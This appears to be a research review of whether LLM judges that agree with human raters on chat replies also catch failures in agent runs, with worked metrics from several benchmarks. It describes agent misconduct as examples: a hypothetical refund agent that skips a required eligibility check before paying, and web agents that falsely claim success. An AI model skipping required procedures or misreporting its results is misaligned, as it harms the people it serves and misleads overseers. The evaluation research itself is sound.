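# Does LLM-judge agreement with human raters on chat carry over to detecting failures in agents?

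## LLM judges, chat ratings and agent failures

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade another model's work. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, score answers in bulk and, increasingly, check agents. An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task over many steps and calls tools, such as a database or a payment service. A judge that graded the way people do would be useful because human graders are slow and expensive, and for most open-ended tasks nobody knows how to write a program that recognises good work.

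The usual evidence that LLM judges grade the way people do comes from chat, where a judge agrees with a human rater on the same replies about as often as another human rater does. Developers rely on this result when they use judges to evaluate agents, but researchers disagree about whether it justifies doing so.

### Running a judge

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the material to grade, a rubric for what counts as good or bad, and a verdict format that a program can read. In one prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give the judge a user's question and two replies. They tell it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour a reply for its length or position. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". Other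 prompts in the study call for a score from 1 to 10 on a single reply, or include a reference answer for comparison.

The order of the replies can change an LLM judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues took pairs of very similar answers and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 24%. This was a hard test, since even a person could not always have told the answers apart. In their main experiment, they also showed the judge every pair in both orders, counted a win only if the same reply won both times, and treated split verdicts as ties.

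### The 2023 chat study

Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all 80 questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training.

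The team then recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for every 20 questions. Each rater saw a question and replies from two anonymous models, read instructions close to those in the judge's prompt, and voted for one reply or a tie. The raters cast about 3,000 votes. The team also sampled 3,000 of the roughly 30,000 votes it had collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better reply.

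In this study, agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen graders cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. Judge–human agreement compares GPT-4 with a human rater, and human–human agreement compares two different people. The MT-Bench figures were as follows.

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |
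| First turn, ties dropped | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Second turn, ties counted | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Second turn, ties dropped | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The often-cited 85% agreement figure leaves out every comparison in which either side voted for a tie or the judge contradicted itself when the answers were swapped. On the first turn, that left 859 of 1,343 votes, so the figure covers the clearer two-thirds of cases. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% when one model was much better. Excluding ties made a similar difference in the Arena votes, where agreement was 64% with ties and 87% without them.

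GPT-4's 85% agreement with human raters, against 81% between humans, doesn't show that it judged better than people. Zheng and colleagues point out that the human–human figure may be too low. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. They therefore also calculated how often single raters matched the majority, which is the ceiling for any judge's agreement with single raters. It was 90% on the first turn, excluding ties.

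Both the judge and the six chatbots are long out of date, but the numbers are still used for comparison. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper about an emotional support system, lists its judges' agreement rates beside the 0.63 and 0.81 that the human raters reached in 2023.

### Later studies of agreement

Researchers have since asked whether matching votes is a strict enough test. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. The judges and three human annotators scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how well it matched a reference answer. A judge that always marks a little too low can correlate almost perfectly with people and still give the wrong marks, so the team used correlation only as a first filter, which 36 judges passed. They then used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two graders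 would reach by chance.

The human annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. Han and colleagues accepted a judge if its kappa with the humans was no more than one standard deviation below that average, and 27 of the 54 judges qualified. Four of these agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. The margin between passing and failing was small. The accepted judges had kappas between 0.753 and 0.813, GPT-4o failed with 0.728, and the standard deviation that sets the cutoff comes from only three pairs of annotators. Still, many models clearly grade like a trained person on this task. But the task is narrow. The paper refers to answers from "agentic pipelines", but the judge reads a single answer next to a correct one, without the steps that produced it.

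In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including models released as recently as March 2026. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with the human votes on 79% to 85% of comparisons. The best score was the same as GPT-4's in 2023, even though models had become much stronger in those three years. A likely reason is that the human votes are noisy, which prevents any judge from agreeing with them much more often than that.

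The same 21 judges differed more on JudgeBench, a set of paired replies labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as maths and coding. *JudgeBench* (2024) originally reported that a judge built on GPT-4o picked the correct reply 57% of the time, little better than chance. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 96%. Some of that rise comes from a different set-up, since GPT-4o itself scored 67% in the newer tests, but most of it must be real progress. However, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and Mixtral 8x22B, which had the highest kappa of all 54 judges in *Judge's Verdict*, came last on JudgeBench. A model can agree closely with human graders when it is given the correct answer but still judge poorly when it has to work out the answer itself.

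LLM judges' agreement with humans can be much lower outside chat and factual questions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of answers about European Court of Human Rights cases, found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 between three LLM judges and the average score of three human annotators. The annotators barely agreed with one another on some of the scores, so their average was an unreliable target. But the LLM judges agreed with one another considerably more than the annotators did, and a developer who had checked them only against each other would have missed their weak correlation with the human scores.

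### One refund, four ways to judge it

None of these studies had a judge look at an agent at work. Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds. The agent can look up orders, run an eligibility check and send payments, and the shop's rules require the check before any payment. A customer asks for a refund because her headphones broke. The agent finds her order, skips the eligibility check, sends $80 and replies, "I'm sorry about the headphones! Your refund of $80 is on its way."

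An agent run, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace, is the full record of this work, including the messages, tool calls, tool results and final reply. A run is a failure if it doesn't achieve the user's goal, breaks a required procedure or causes a side effect that nobody asked for. The refund run failed by that standard, even if the customer turns out to be eligible. Studies define failure differently, and some consider only whether the agent completed the task.

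Someone could ask a judge about this run in at least four ways.

Raters in MT-Bench choose the better of two replies. A rater could compare the agent's message this way with one from a more careful agent, which ran the check, found that the return period had lapsed and politely declined the refund. A rater who sees only the two messages may well have a sincere preference for the one with the refund, even though that run failed.

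A judge can also score a single reply on a scale. The refund message is short, friendly and clear, and deserves a high mark for all three. Zheng and colleagues also tested this format, having GPT-4 score replies separately and treating the higher-scored one as its choice. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater in 85% of first-turn comparisons, the same rate as when it compared replies directly. With ties included, agreement based on separate scores fell to 60%.

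Deciding whether the run succeeded is a different job, because the answer is pass or fail and the judge needs to know the shop's rules and what the agent did. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared such a judge with three expert annotators on 100 runs of agents that use tools. The judge and the annotators received the same criteria for completing the task and the same list of differences in the database, so that they wouldn't disagree just because one had more information. The annotators had to trace any discrepancy back to its cause in the run and check that the agent had met each of the user's requests.

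The hardest task is finding the faulty step. In the refund run, that step is the payment, because that is where the missing check became a breach. This task seems hard for judges even when they are told what to look for. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested four judges on 57 runs, most of which had failed. All four named the same step in only 3 runs, though in 56 of the 57 at least two judges came within one step of each other. Several judges also changed their answer when asked again, so part of the disagreement is noise.

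### What changes between chat and agents

Going from chat ratings to agent failures changes two things at once: the question and the object.

Chat ratings record which reply people prefer, whereas detecting agent failures requires checking for faults. Raters can prefer one reply even when both are bad. If most of them prefer reply A, then A is the preferred reply, and they can't have overlooked a fact that would make this wrong. But whether a refund agent ran the eligibility check doesn't depend on what raters think, so an LLM judge can get it wrong, and so can a human reviewer in a hurry.

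Asking a judge to find errors instead of predicting preferences causes trouble even when the text being judged is short. The reshuffled rankings on JudgeBench are one sign of this, since the judges there read only pairs of replies, though harder subjects may explain part of the change. In an older example from the MT-Bench paper, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of the problems when asked directly, but the answers it was shown misled it. When GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then given that solution as a reference, the number fell to 3 of 20. Today's judges are far better at maths, but the result shows that a judge can agree with human preferences as often as humans agree with each other and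 still be bad at spotting errors.

A judge on MT-Bench reads a question, a follow-up and two short conversations, while a judge of agents may have to assess a much longer run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes runs in which computer-use agents take hundreds of steps across tens of subgoals. Its judges have to work out which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the step brought it any closer. How the agent reached the end state matters as well as the end state itself.

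With a long run, someone also has to decide how much of it the judge sees. This choice doesn't arise with a single chat reply. For the refund run, the judge could see every tool call or just the customer's request and the agent's closing message. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a similar case by simulating a support desk and inserting faults into correct runs. Four types of fault leave the final reply unchanged. A judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell these faulty runs from the correct ones, however well it agrees with people about replies.

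When a judge does badly on agent runs, either change could be the cause, and telling which takes an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed. Good results also need to be tested against each change separately, because a judge can agree with people about which of two agents wrote the nicer closing message without handling either change.

### The measures

The studies report results using a few measures whose names can be misleading. In one small example, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on 80 computer tasks. Each agent had three attempts at a task, and the task counted as a pass if any attempt met every item on a checklist. The paper's percentages work out to these counts.

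| | Humans: failed | Humans: passed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: failed | 60 | 5 |
| Judge: passed | 0 | 15 |

To test a judge, researchers need a reference label, the verdict they treat as true. Here the label comes from human reviewers, while in other studies it comes from a program that checks the final state of the agent's environment, such as the shop's database.

The base rate is the share of cases that truly failed. Here it is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

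Recall on failures, also called sensitivity, is the share of true failures that the judge flags. This judge flagged 60 of 60.

The judge flagged 5 of the 20 cases that humans had passed, a false-alarm rate of 25%. Specificity is one minus that rate, or 75%.

A false pass is a failure that the judge accepts. There were none here, but the run in the refund example would be one if a judge accepted it.

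Many papers treat success as the thing to detect, which changes what "recall" and "false positive" mean. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports a "recall" of 0.750 for its judge, meaning the judge accepted 75% of the good work. A reader who took this for recall on failures would conclude that the judge missed a quarter of them, but it missed none. In such papers, a "false positive" is a failure that the judge passed, which is the more dangerous error when a developer relies on the judge to catch failures.

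*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines raw agreement as the share of cases on which judge and human give the same verdict. Here it is 75 of 80, or 94%.

Cohen's kappa corrects that figure for luck. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that would arise if both graders handed out their verdicts at random but kept to their usual proportions. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

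The human raters marked 75% of the tasks as failed, and the judge marked 81.25% as failed. If their verdicts were independent, they would both say "failed" in 0.75 × 0.8125 = 61% of cases and both say "passed" in 0.25 × 0.1875 = 5%, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is about 0.66. The observed agreement (p_o) is 0.94, which gives a kappa of 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Raw agreement and kappa both shift with the base rate of failure, even when the judge's skill stays the same.

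Comparing a paper's agreement rate with its kappa can mislead if the two were computed on different cases. Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had kappas of only around 0.5. Chance agreement, their explanation, can account for only part of that gap, because two graders who use two labels equally often and agree 85% of the time have a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure also leaves out the comparisons that humans called ties, whereas the kappa appears to include them, and judges and humans disagree most on ties.

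AUROC applies to judges that score how suspect each run looks instead of giving it a pass or fail. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every failed run above every sound one gives 1. AUROC does not determine where the cut-off between pass and fail should be.

### Three views

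Researchers have drawn three conclusions about whether chat agreement carries over to agents. The most optimistic is that judges agree with people about agent runs as well as they do about chat. *EVIDENT* (2026) supports this view with three judges that matched the human labels on 88% to 92% of 126 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.87. The opposing view is that a high agreement figure can hide many missed failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) criticizes research on agreement for testing whether a judge ranks like a human and never testing what it misses. A third view is that no agreement figure transfers well from one setting to another, and that developers have to validate a judge wherever they plan to use it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) supports this with earlier comparisons in which reliability varied a great deal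 with the dataset, the judge model, the property being evaluated and how the human labels were produced.

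## The view that judges agree with people on agent runs too

Benchmark authors have good reason to check how they decide which agent runs succeeded, because a bad judge would distort every score they publish. *EVIDENT* is one of several 2026 papers that compared LLM judges with people on agent runs and found close agreement. Four others support this finding, and three of them also give enough detail to estimate how many failures the judges caught.

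### Four checks against human labels

The closest agreement comes from *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests phone agents on 130 requests with missing details, such as booking the user's "usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The agent must work out some details from a log of the user's past activity and ask the user for the rest. Each task has about five criteria, and a run succeeds only if it meets all of them.

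The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, saw the criteria, the agent's actions, the screenshots and the final answer. Unlike the agent, it also saw a profile of the user's preferences and the details the user had in mind for the request, such as the number of guests. Two annotators marked 50 runs each against the same criteria. The judge agreed with the annotator's verdict on 97% of the runs (kappa 0.94) and on 95.7% of the individual criteria (kappa 0.89).

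The simulated iPhone in that test comes from an earlier benchmark, *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026). It has 26 apps filled with one fictional person's messages, payments and bookings, and 133 tasks for agents, each with about eight criteria. Four annotators split 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 between them and marked each criterion, then the run as a whole.

The team had GPT-5.4 Mini judge these runs in two ways. In one, it read the whole run, including every action and screenshot, and agreed with the annotators on 89% of runs, with a kappa of 0.77. In the other, it judged each step separately, and a criterion counted as met if the judge accepted it at any step. Agreement fell to 80% and kappa to 0.61, mainly because this version was too lenient. A run can have 50 steps, and one mistaken "yes" at any of them was enough for the criterion to count as met.

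*MM-ToolSandBox* has the most careful human labels of the four. Its agents must read images and act on them with tools, and a run passes only if the agent completes the task, follows instructions, uses its tools validly, gets its facts right and causes no side effects. Three experts independently labelled all 100 runs, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.78. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the expert majority on 86% of runs, with a kappa of 0.71. That kappa is slightly lower than the experts' with one another, even though a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. The team had also picked this judge from three candidates because it agreed best with experts and wrongly passed the fewest failed runs, so its result may not be typical of LLM judges.

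Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, tested agreement on a smaller question, whether an agent achieved a single subgoal. Their framework, TED, breaks each task into subgoals and describes each one in a short sentence called a grading note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi." The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the tool calls and decides several times whether the agent achieved the subgoal, and TED uses the majority verdict. Human annotators labelled the same subgoals. For runs by an agent built on GPT-5, kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.84 on 42 subgoals from airline bookings and 0.92 on 31 subgoals from phone-assistant tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders.

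Those two figures are often quoted, but Chong and colleagues tested runs by four agents, and the kappas ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. The two lowest, 0.60 and 0.71, came from the agent built on GPT-4.1, the same model as the judge. The samples are too small to show whether the judge is more lenient toward an agent built on its own model. A kappa of 0.92 on 31 subgoals means one disagreement. The 0.60, on 40 subgoals, may mean only three, because this agent achieved most of its subgoals, and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The annotators could also mark a subgoal as ambiguous, and the team counted every such case as agreement with the judge, which can only raise the figures.

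### How many failures the judges caught

All four teams lead with agreement or kappa. Recall on failures matters more for catching failures, and only *MM-ToolSandBox* comes close to reporting it, by giving the share of failed runs that its judge passed. The two phone benchmarks publish enough data to calculate recall or put a limit on it. In the table, the agreement figures and kappas come from the papers, and most values in the last two columns are calculated from the papers' other numbers.

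| | Runs | Human label | Agreement | Kappa | Failed runs caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | 100 | One annotator per run | 97% | 0.94 | At least 92% | At most 8% |
| Jang and colleagues, whole run | 128 | One annotator per run | 89% | 0.77 | 70 of 76 (92%) | 8 of 52 (15%) |
| Jang and colleagues, step by step | 128 | One annotator per run | 80% | 0.61 | About 56 of 76 (74%) | About 5 of 52 (10%) |
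| *MM-ToolSandBox* | 100 | Majority of three experts | 86% | 0.71 | 54 of 56 (96%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

Ning and colleagues don't say whether their judge was too lenient or too strict in the three runs where it disagreed with the annotators. But even if all three were failed runs that the judge passed, a kappa of 0.94 would require at least 38 failed runs, so the judge would have caught at least 35 of 38. *iOSWorld* lists its whole-run judge's disagreements by direction. One of its tables gives a lower human pass rate than the 52 of 128 used here, but 52 is the number that fits the published kappa.

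These results are the strongest evidence for the optimistic view. Apart from the step-by-step version, the judges missed fewer than one in ten failed runs. The samples are small, so the true miss rates could be somewhat higher. The 95% confidence interval for recall is 84% to 97% for the whole-run judge in *iOSWorld* and 88% to nearly 100% in *MM-ToolSandBox*. The *MM-ToolSandBox* judge also wrongly failed runs more often than it wrongly passed them, which is the safer kind of error. It passed 34 runs, while the experts passed 44.

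But the agreement figures are a poor guide to which judge catches the most failures. Jang and colleagues tried five other models as whole-run judges, and of these the full-size GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotators least, with a kappa of 0.51. Yet it passed only one of the 76 failed runs, the fewest the paper reports for any judge. Its kappa was low because it also rejected 27 of the 52 sound runs.

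The judges also did worse on individual criteria than on whole runs. In *iOSWorld*, agents left about 360 of 1,094 criteria unmet. The whole-run judge marked 79 of these (22%) as met. The step-by-step judge marked 188 (52%) as met, yet still agreed with people on 81% of all criteria. The whole-run judge still caught 92% of failed runs because there were nearly five unmet criteria for each failed run, so it usually had several chances to notice a problem.

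That makes the 92% less reassuring for agents that rarely fail badly. The refund agent's only fault was a missing check, so a judge has only one chance to catch a run like that. If agents improve until most of their failures are like this one, recall could fall even though the judge is no worse.

The whole-run judge's accuracy also seems to depend on the kind of criterion. It made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, which can be decided from a screenshot. It was wrong on 15% of the 166 criteria about what the agent reported or answered, and people also have more room to disagree about those.

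All this may matter less to a benchmark's authors than to a developer. Benchmarks mainly rank agents, and a judge that is equally strict with every agent can get many verdicts wrong without changing the order. *MM-ToolSandBox* scored all the runs again with two other judges, and the ranking of the agents barely changed (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99). But a developer who wants to stop a bad refund needs the verdict on that run to be right.

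### From chat to agents, in steps

So far the evidence concerns agent runs only. To get from there to the claim that a good record on chat tells you how a judge will do on agents, the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. LLM judges agree with human raters about chat replies.
2. Judging chat replies and judging agent runs both depend on a general ability to read and reason.
3. LLM judges also agree with people about agent runs.
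4. So a judge's agreement with people on chat is a fair guide to its reliability on agent runs.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured agreement on chat and argued that strong judges match human preferences well. *EVIDENT* and the four benchmark papers here measured agreement on agent runs. None of the four benchmark papers argues that the two tasks depend on the same ability, or that chat agreement predicts anything about agents. Jang and colleagues and Ning and colleagues cite the 2023 study as the source of the method, then run their own checks. Chong and colleagues don't cite it and leave open-ended conversation to future work.

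When people adopt a judge, they tend to assume that its agreement with human raters on chat carries over to agents, but these authors don't defend that position. If anything, they seem to have doubted it, because they collected human labels for 100 runs of up to 50 steps each. That is slow work, and they could have skipped it if they had fully trusted the chat figures.

It is still reasonable to think that judging chat and judging agent runs draw on a shared general ability. A model that loses track of a two-turn conversation is unlikely to follow a run of 50 steps, and a model that misreads instructions will misread them in both settings. Judges that are very poor on chat are therefore unlikely to be excellent on agent runs.

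But judges could agree with people on both chat and agent runs for different reasons, in which case high agreement on one wouldn't reliably predict high agreement on the other. To show that chat agreement is predictive, someone would have to test the same judges on both tasks and find that those that do better on chat also do better on agent runs. None of the four teams reports testing its judge on chat ratings. The closest comparison is in *MM-ToolSandBox*, where an LLM plays the user and the judge also had to decide whether this simulated user had behaved coherently. The judge agreed with people 77% of the time on that question, compared with 86% on whether the agent had succeeded. Neither question is a chat rating, but the gap suggests that agreement depends on what a judge has to decide.

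*iOSWorld* also provides some indirect evidence. Changing how GPT-5.4 Mini read the agent runs moved its kappa from 0.77 to 0.61. Changing the agent had a similar effect. The whole-run judge's kappa was 0.60 on 32 runs by GPT-5.4 Mini itself and 0.49 on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash. Jang and colleagues attribute part of this to the small samples and less careful labelling, and they may be right. Still, the judge passed 5 of the 36 failed runs in these two sets (again working back from the published rates), compared with 6 of 76 in the original set. GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement with people on chat can't predict differences like these because it doesn't vary with the agent or the set-up.

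The full-size GPT-5.4's low agreement is harder to interpret. If general ability determined how well a judge agrees with people, the larger model should have beaten GPT-5.4 Mini, but it came last of six. A defender of the view could reply that it understood the runs but set a higher bar for success, which fits the fact that it rejected the run in 27 of its 28 disagreements. That reply is compatible with a shared ability, but it weakens the case for relying on chat figures. Choosing the better of two replies doesn't require a threshold for success, so a judge's close agreement with people's preferences doesn't show where it will set one.

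### Judging with the answers in hand

A simpler explanation for the high agreement on agent runs is that the judges were told what to check. All four benchmarks gave the judge criteria written for the particular task, or subgoals that served the same purpose. *iPrefBench* also gave the judge the correct values.

Models that fail most of a benchmark's tasks as agents can still judge runs on it well. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 34% of the tasks in *MM-ToolSandBox* as an agent, but missed only 2 of 56 failures as a judge. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 39% of the tasks in *iPrefBench* and agreed with the annotators on 97% of runs. GPT-5.4 Mini never scored above 26% in *iOSWorld*, but caught 92% of the failed runs there. Checking work against a list of requirements is evidently much easier than doing the work. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong maths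 answers when given a reference solution.

This partly supports the optimistic view, because it means a judge doesn't have to be better than the agent, which would be a serious obstacle as agents improve. But the results apply to judges with good criteria, and someone has to produce those. Jang and colleagues had people carry out every task by hand, and 44 of their 175 candidate tasks needed corrections, some because their criteria referred to app states nobody could reach. A benchmark team can do this once and use the criteria for every agent it tests. A shop whose agent handles live requests meets a new case with every customer, so it can write down general rules but can't give the judge the correct outcome in advance.

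None of these papers reports results without the criteria, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from them. The two phone benchmarks can be roughly compared because they use the same simulator and both have a judge read the whole run. Agreement was 97% in *iPrefBench* and 89% in *iOSWorld*. *iPrefBench* gave its judge the intended values, had fewer criteria per task and told the judge to apply each one literally. It also used a different judge model, so the gap can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

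Criteria also decide what counts as a failure. Take the refund run again, with two grading notes in the style of TED: the agent should find the order, and it should refund $80. The run satisfies both, so the judge and a human annotator using the same notes would both pass it, and the study would record perfect agreement about a run that broke the shop's rules. A third note, that the agent should check eligibility before paying, would lead both to the missing step. TED's notes can cover the order of tool calls, so the method allows such a note, but the person writing the notes has to think of it.

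Most of the criteria in these benchmarks check whether the right things happened, and fewer check whether anything else did. For part of their test, Chong and colleagues took tasks from ToolSandbox, an older benchmark that lists events that must happen in a run and events that must not. They turned the required events into grading notes and left out the forbidden ones. An agent that did everything the user wanted could therefore get full marks even if it also did something forbidden. *MM-ToolSandBox* is the exception, since a run fails if the agent causes a side effect. Its result is therefore the most relevant of the four to failure in the broad sense, although 56 failed runs are too few to show how well its judge handles side effects.

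Even the three experts in that study couldn't have caught every failure the judge missed. They worked from the same information as the judge, so the comparison can't show whether that information was sufficient. If a failure left no trace in it, the experts and the judge would all pass the run, and their agreement would count as a success for the judge. The authors accept that their judge "may systematically miss certain failure modes." Chong and colleagues describe one such case in their own framework, where the judge reads the record of the run but has no access to the database. If a change to the database never took effect and nothing in the record shows it, neither the judge nor an annotator reading the same record can detect the failure. Detecting it takes a reference label from outside the record, such as a direct check of the database or a fault that the researchers planted themselves.

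## The view that agreement conceals missed failures

Critics argue that agreement figures don't show how many failures a judge misses. The operator of an agent that handles refunds, for example, needs to know how many bad refunds the judge will let through. If most refunds are sound, a judge can agree with human raters on nearly all cases and still accept most of the bad ones.

### Errors in single replies

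The problem appeared in single replies before anyone tested it much on agents. For *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) collected 900 replies from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on three tasks: writing a maths problem that met a list of requirements, checking each part of a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question could be answered or rested on a mistake. The material was short and needed only high-school maths or facts from Wikipedia. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled the replies as containing an error or not, and a second person checked every label. About 62% of GPT-4's replies contained an error.

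The team then asked 12 models whether each reply contained an error. Here are the shares of errors in GPT-4's replies that two of the strongest models caught, along with the results for human experts on a smaller sample.

| | Maths problems | Checking claims | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 59.5% | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9% | 38.6% | 26.4% |
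| Human experts | 81.8% | 95.5% | 86.4% |

When GPT-4 reported an error, it was right 88% to 95% of the time, but it reported few errors. Taking a majority vote among several models didn't help, nor did giving the judge written steps to follow.

GPT-4 caught a far larger share of the errors in Llama 2's replies, at 87%, 55% and 62% on the same three tasks. Claude 3 Opus did better on Llama 2's replies than on GPT-4's only for the maths problems, and worse on the other two tasks, so the difference may not be only that a weaker model's errors are easier to spot. GPT-4 may have struggled partly with errors of the kind it makes itself, which would be a concern for any developer whose judge and agent are built on the same model.

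Kamoi and colleagues also compared the 12 models' results with their ratings on Chatbot Arena. Models with higher ratings had higher precision but lower recall. An Arena rating measures how much people like a model's own replies, and a model can write well without being a good judge, so this result doesn't prove that chat results fail to transfer. Some of the weaker models' recall also came from flagging almost everything. Llama 2 13B caught 81% of the errors in GPT-4's replies about answerable questions, but only 62% of its flags were correct, about the same as if it had flagged replies at random.

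Still, these replies were no harder to read than those in MT-Bench, where GPT-4 did well. This suggests that part of the loss comes from asking judges to find mistakes rather than predict people's preferences, even when no agents are involved. The evidence is indirect, because Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks on which GPT-4 would make mistakes and didn't also ask the judges which replies people would prefer.

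*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of an agreement figure hiding missed errors. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

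A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of the feedback (0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25), while a judge that accepted everything would agree on 92.5%. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, catching 53.5%, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback, the most of any judge.

### What newer judges miss

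Most of these judges are now old, and newer ones are much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as the jump in JudgeBench scores showed. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports similar progress on an older test of finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Earlier models did poorly on all five of the test's tasks, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, now score almost perfectly on some of them.

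Progress has been uneven across types of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find errors planted in explanations of images. Depending on the model, the judges caught 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details, but only 30% to 68% of omissions. Three of the six were small open models, which may explain some of the low scores, but omissions were the hardest type for every model. Omissions, such as the refund agent's skipped eligibility check, leave no faulty text for a judge to find.

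Newer judges also miss small errors in long documents. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect legal citations that name the right case but point to the wrong passage. GPT-5.4 detected 48.5% of these errors in court opinions, and 59.8% when set to reason at length. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest recall on these errors, 82.7%, but no model combined high recall with few false alarms.

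### Web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of LLM judges on agent runs. It covers 1,302 runs by four web-browsing agents on tasks from five existing benchmarks, such as shopping, posting on forums and updating schedules in office software. Six experts on web agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning, then marked whether each run had achieved its goal and, separately, whether it had caused side effects or got stuck repeating actions. A second annotator relabelled one agent's runs on one benchmark and agreed with the original labels on success 89.3% of the time.

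The team tested 12 judges on 1,106 of the runs, and none had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had actually failed. The team cared about precision because developers train new agents on runs that a judge has approved, and an agent trained on failures learns to repeat them.

The 70% figure measures precision, not recall on failures, though people often cite it as evidence that judges miss failures. The paper's percentages work out to 295 successful runs and 811 failed ones, which is enough to calculate that recall. The table compares the most precise judge, the least precise one, and the original benchmarks' automatic scoring rules.

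| | Precision | Failed runs caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 70% | 705 of 811 (87%) | 50 of 295 (17%) |
| NNetNav judge | 53% | 591 of 811 (73%) | 52 of 295 (18%) |
| Benchmark rules | 84% | 779 of 811 (96%) | 130 of 295 (44%) |

The GPT-4o judge caught 87% of the failures, but its precision was low because the agents failed so often. The 13% it missed came to 106 runs, or 30% of the 351 it approved. Across the 12 judges, recall on failures ranged from 73% to 88%. That is worse than the 92% to 96% in the benchmark authors' own checks, where newer judges had criteria written for each task, but much better than the 2024 results on single replies. *AgentRewardBench* therefore supports the critics less than its headline suggests. It gives stronger evidence that a judge with fairly good recall can still approve many failed runs.

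The benchmark rules had the opposite fault, rejecting 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one task, the user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park fails, because the rule accepts only the name on its own. If a study tests judges against programmed rules like these, it will count a false pass against the judge whenever the rules fail a successful run and the judge accepts it.

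The GPT-4o judge was also stricter with some agents than others, which changed their ranking. On tasks from WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, experts found that the agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 42% of the time and the one built on Qwen2.5-VL 33%. The judge's figures were 50% and 53%.

Judges made some errors because they did not read the request closely. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped there, but the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal. Judges also tended to believe agents that wrongly claimed success.

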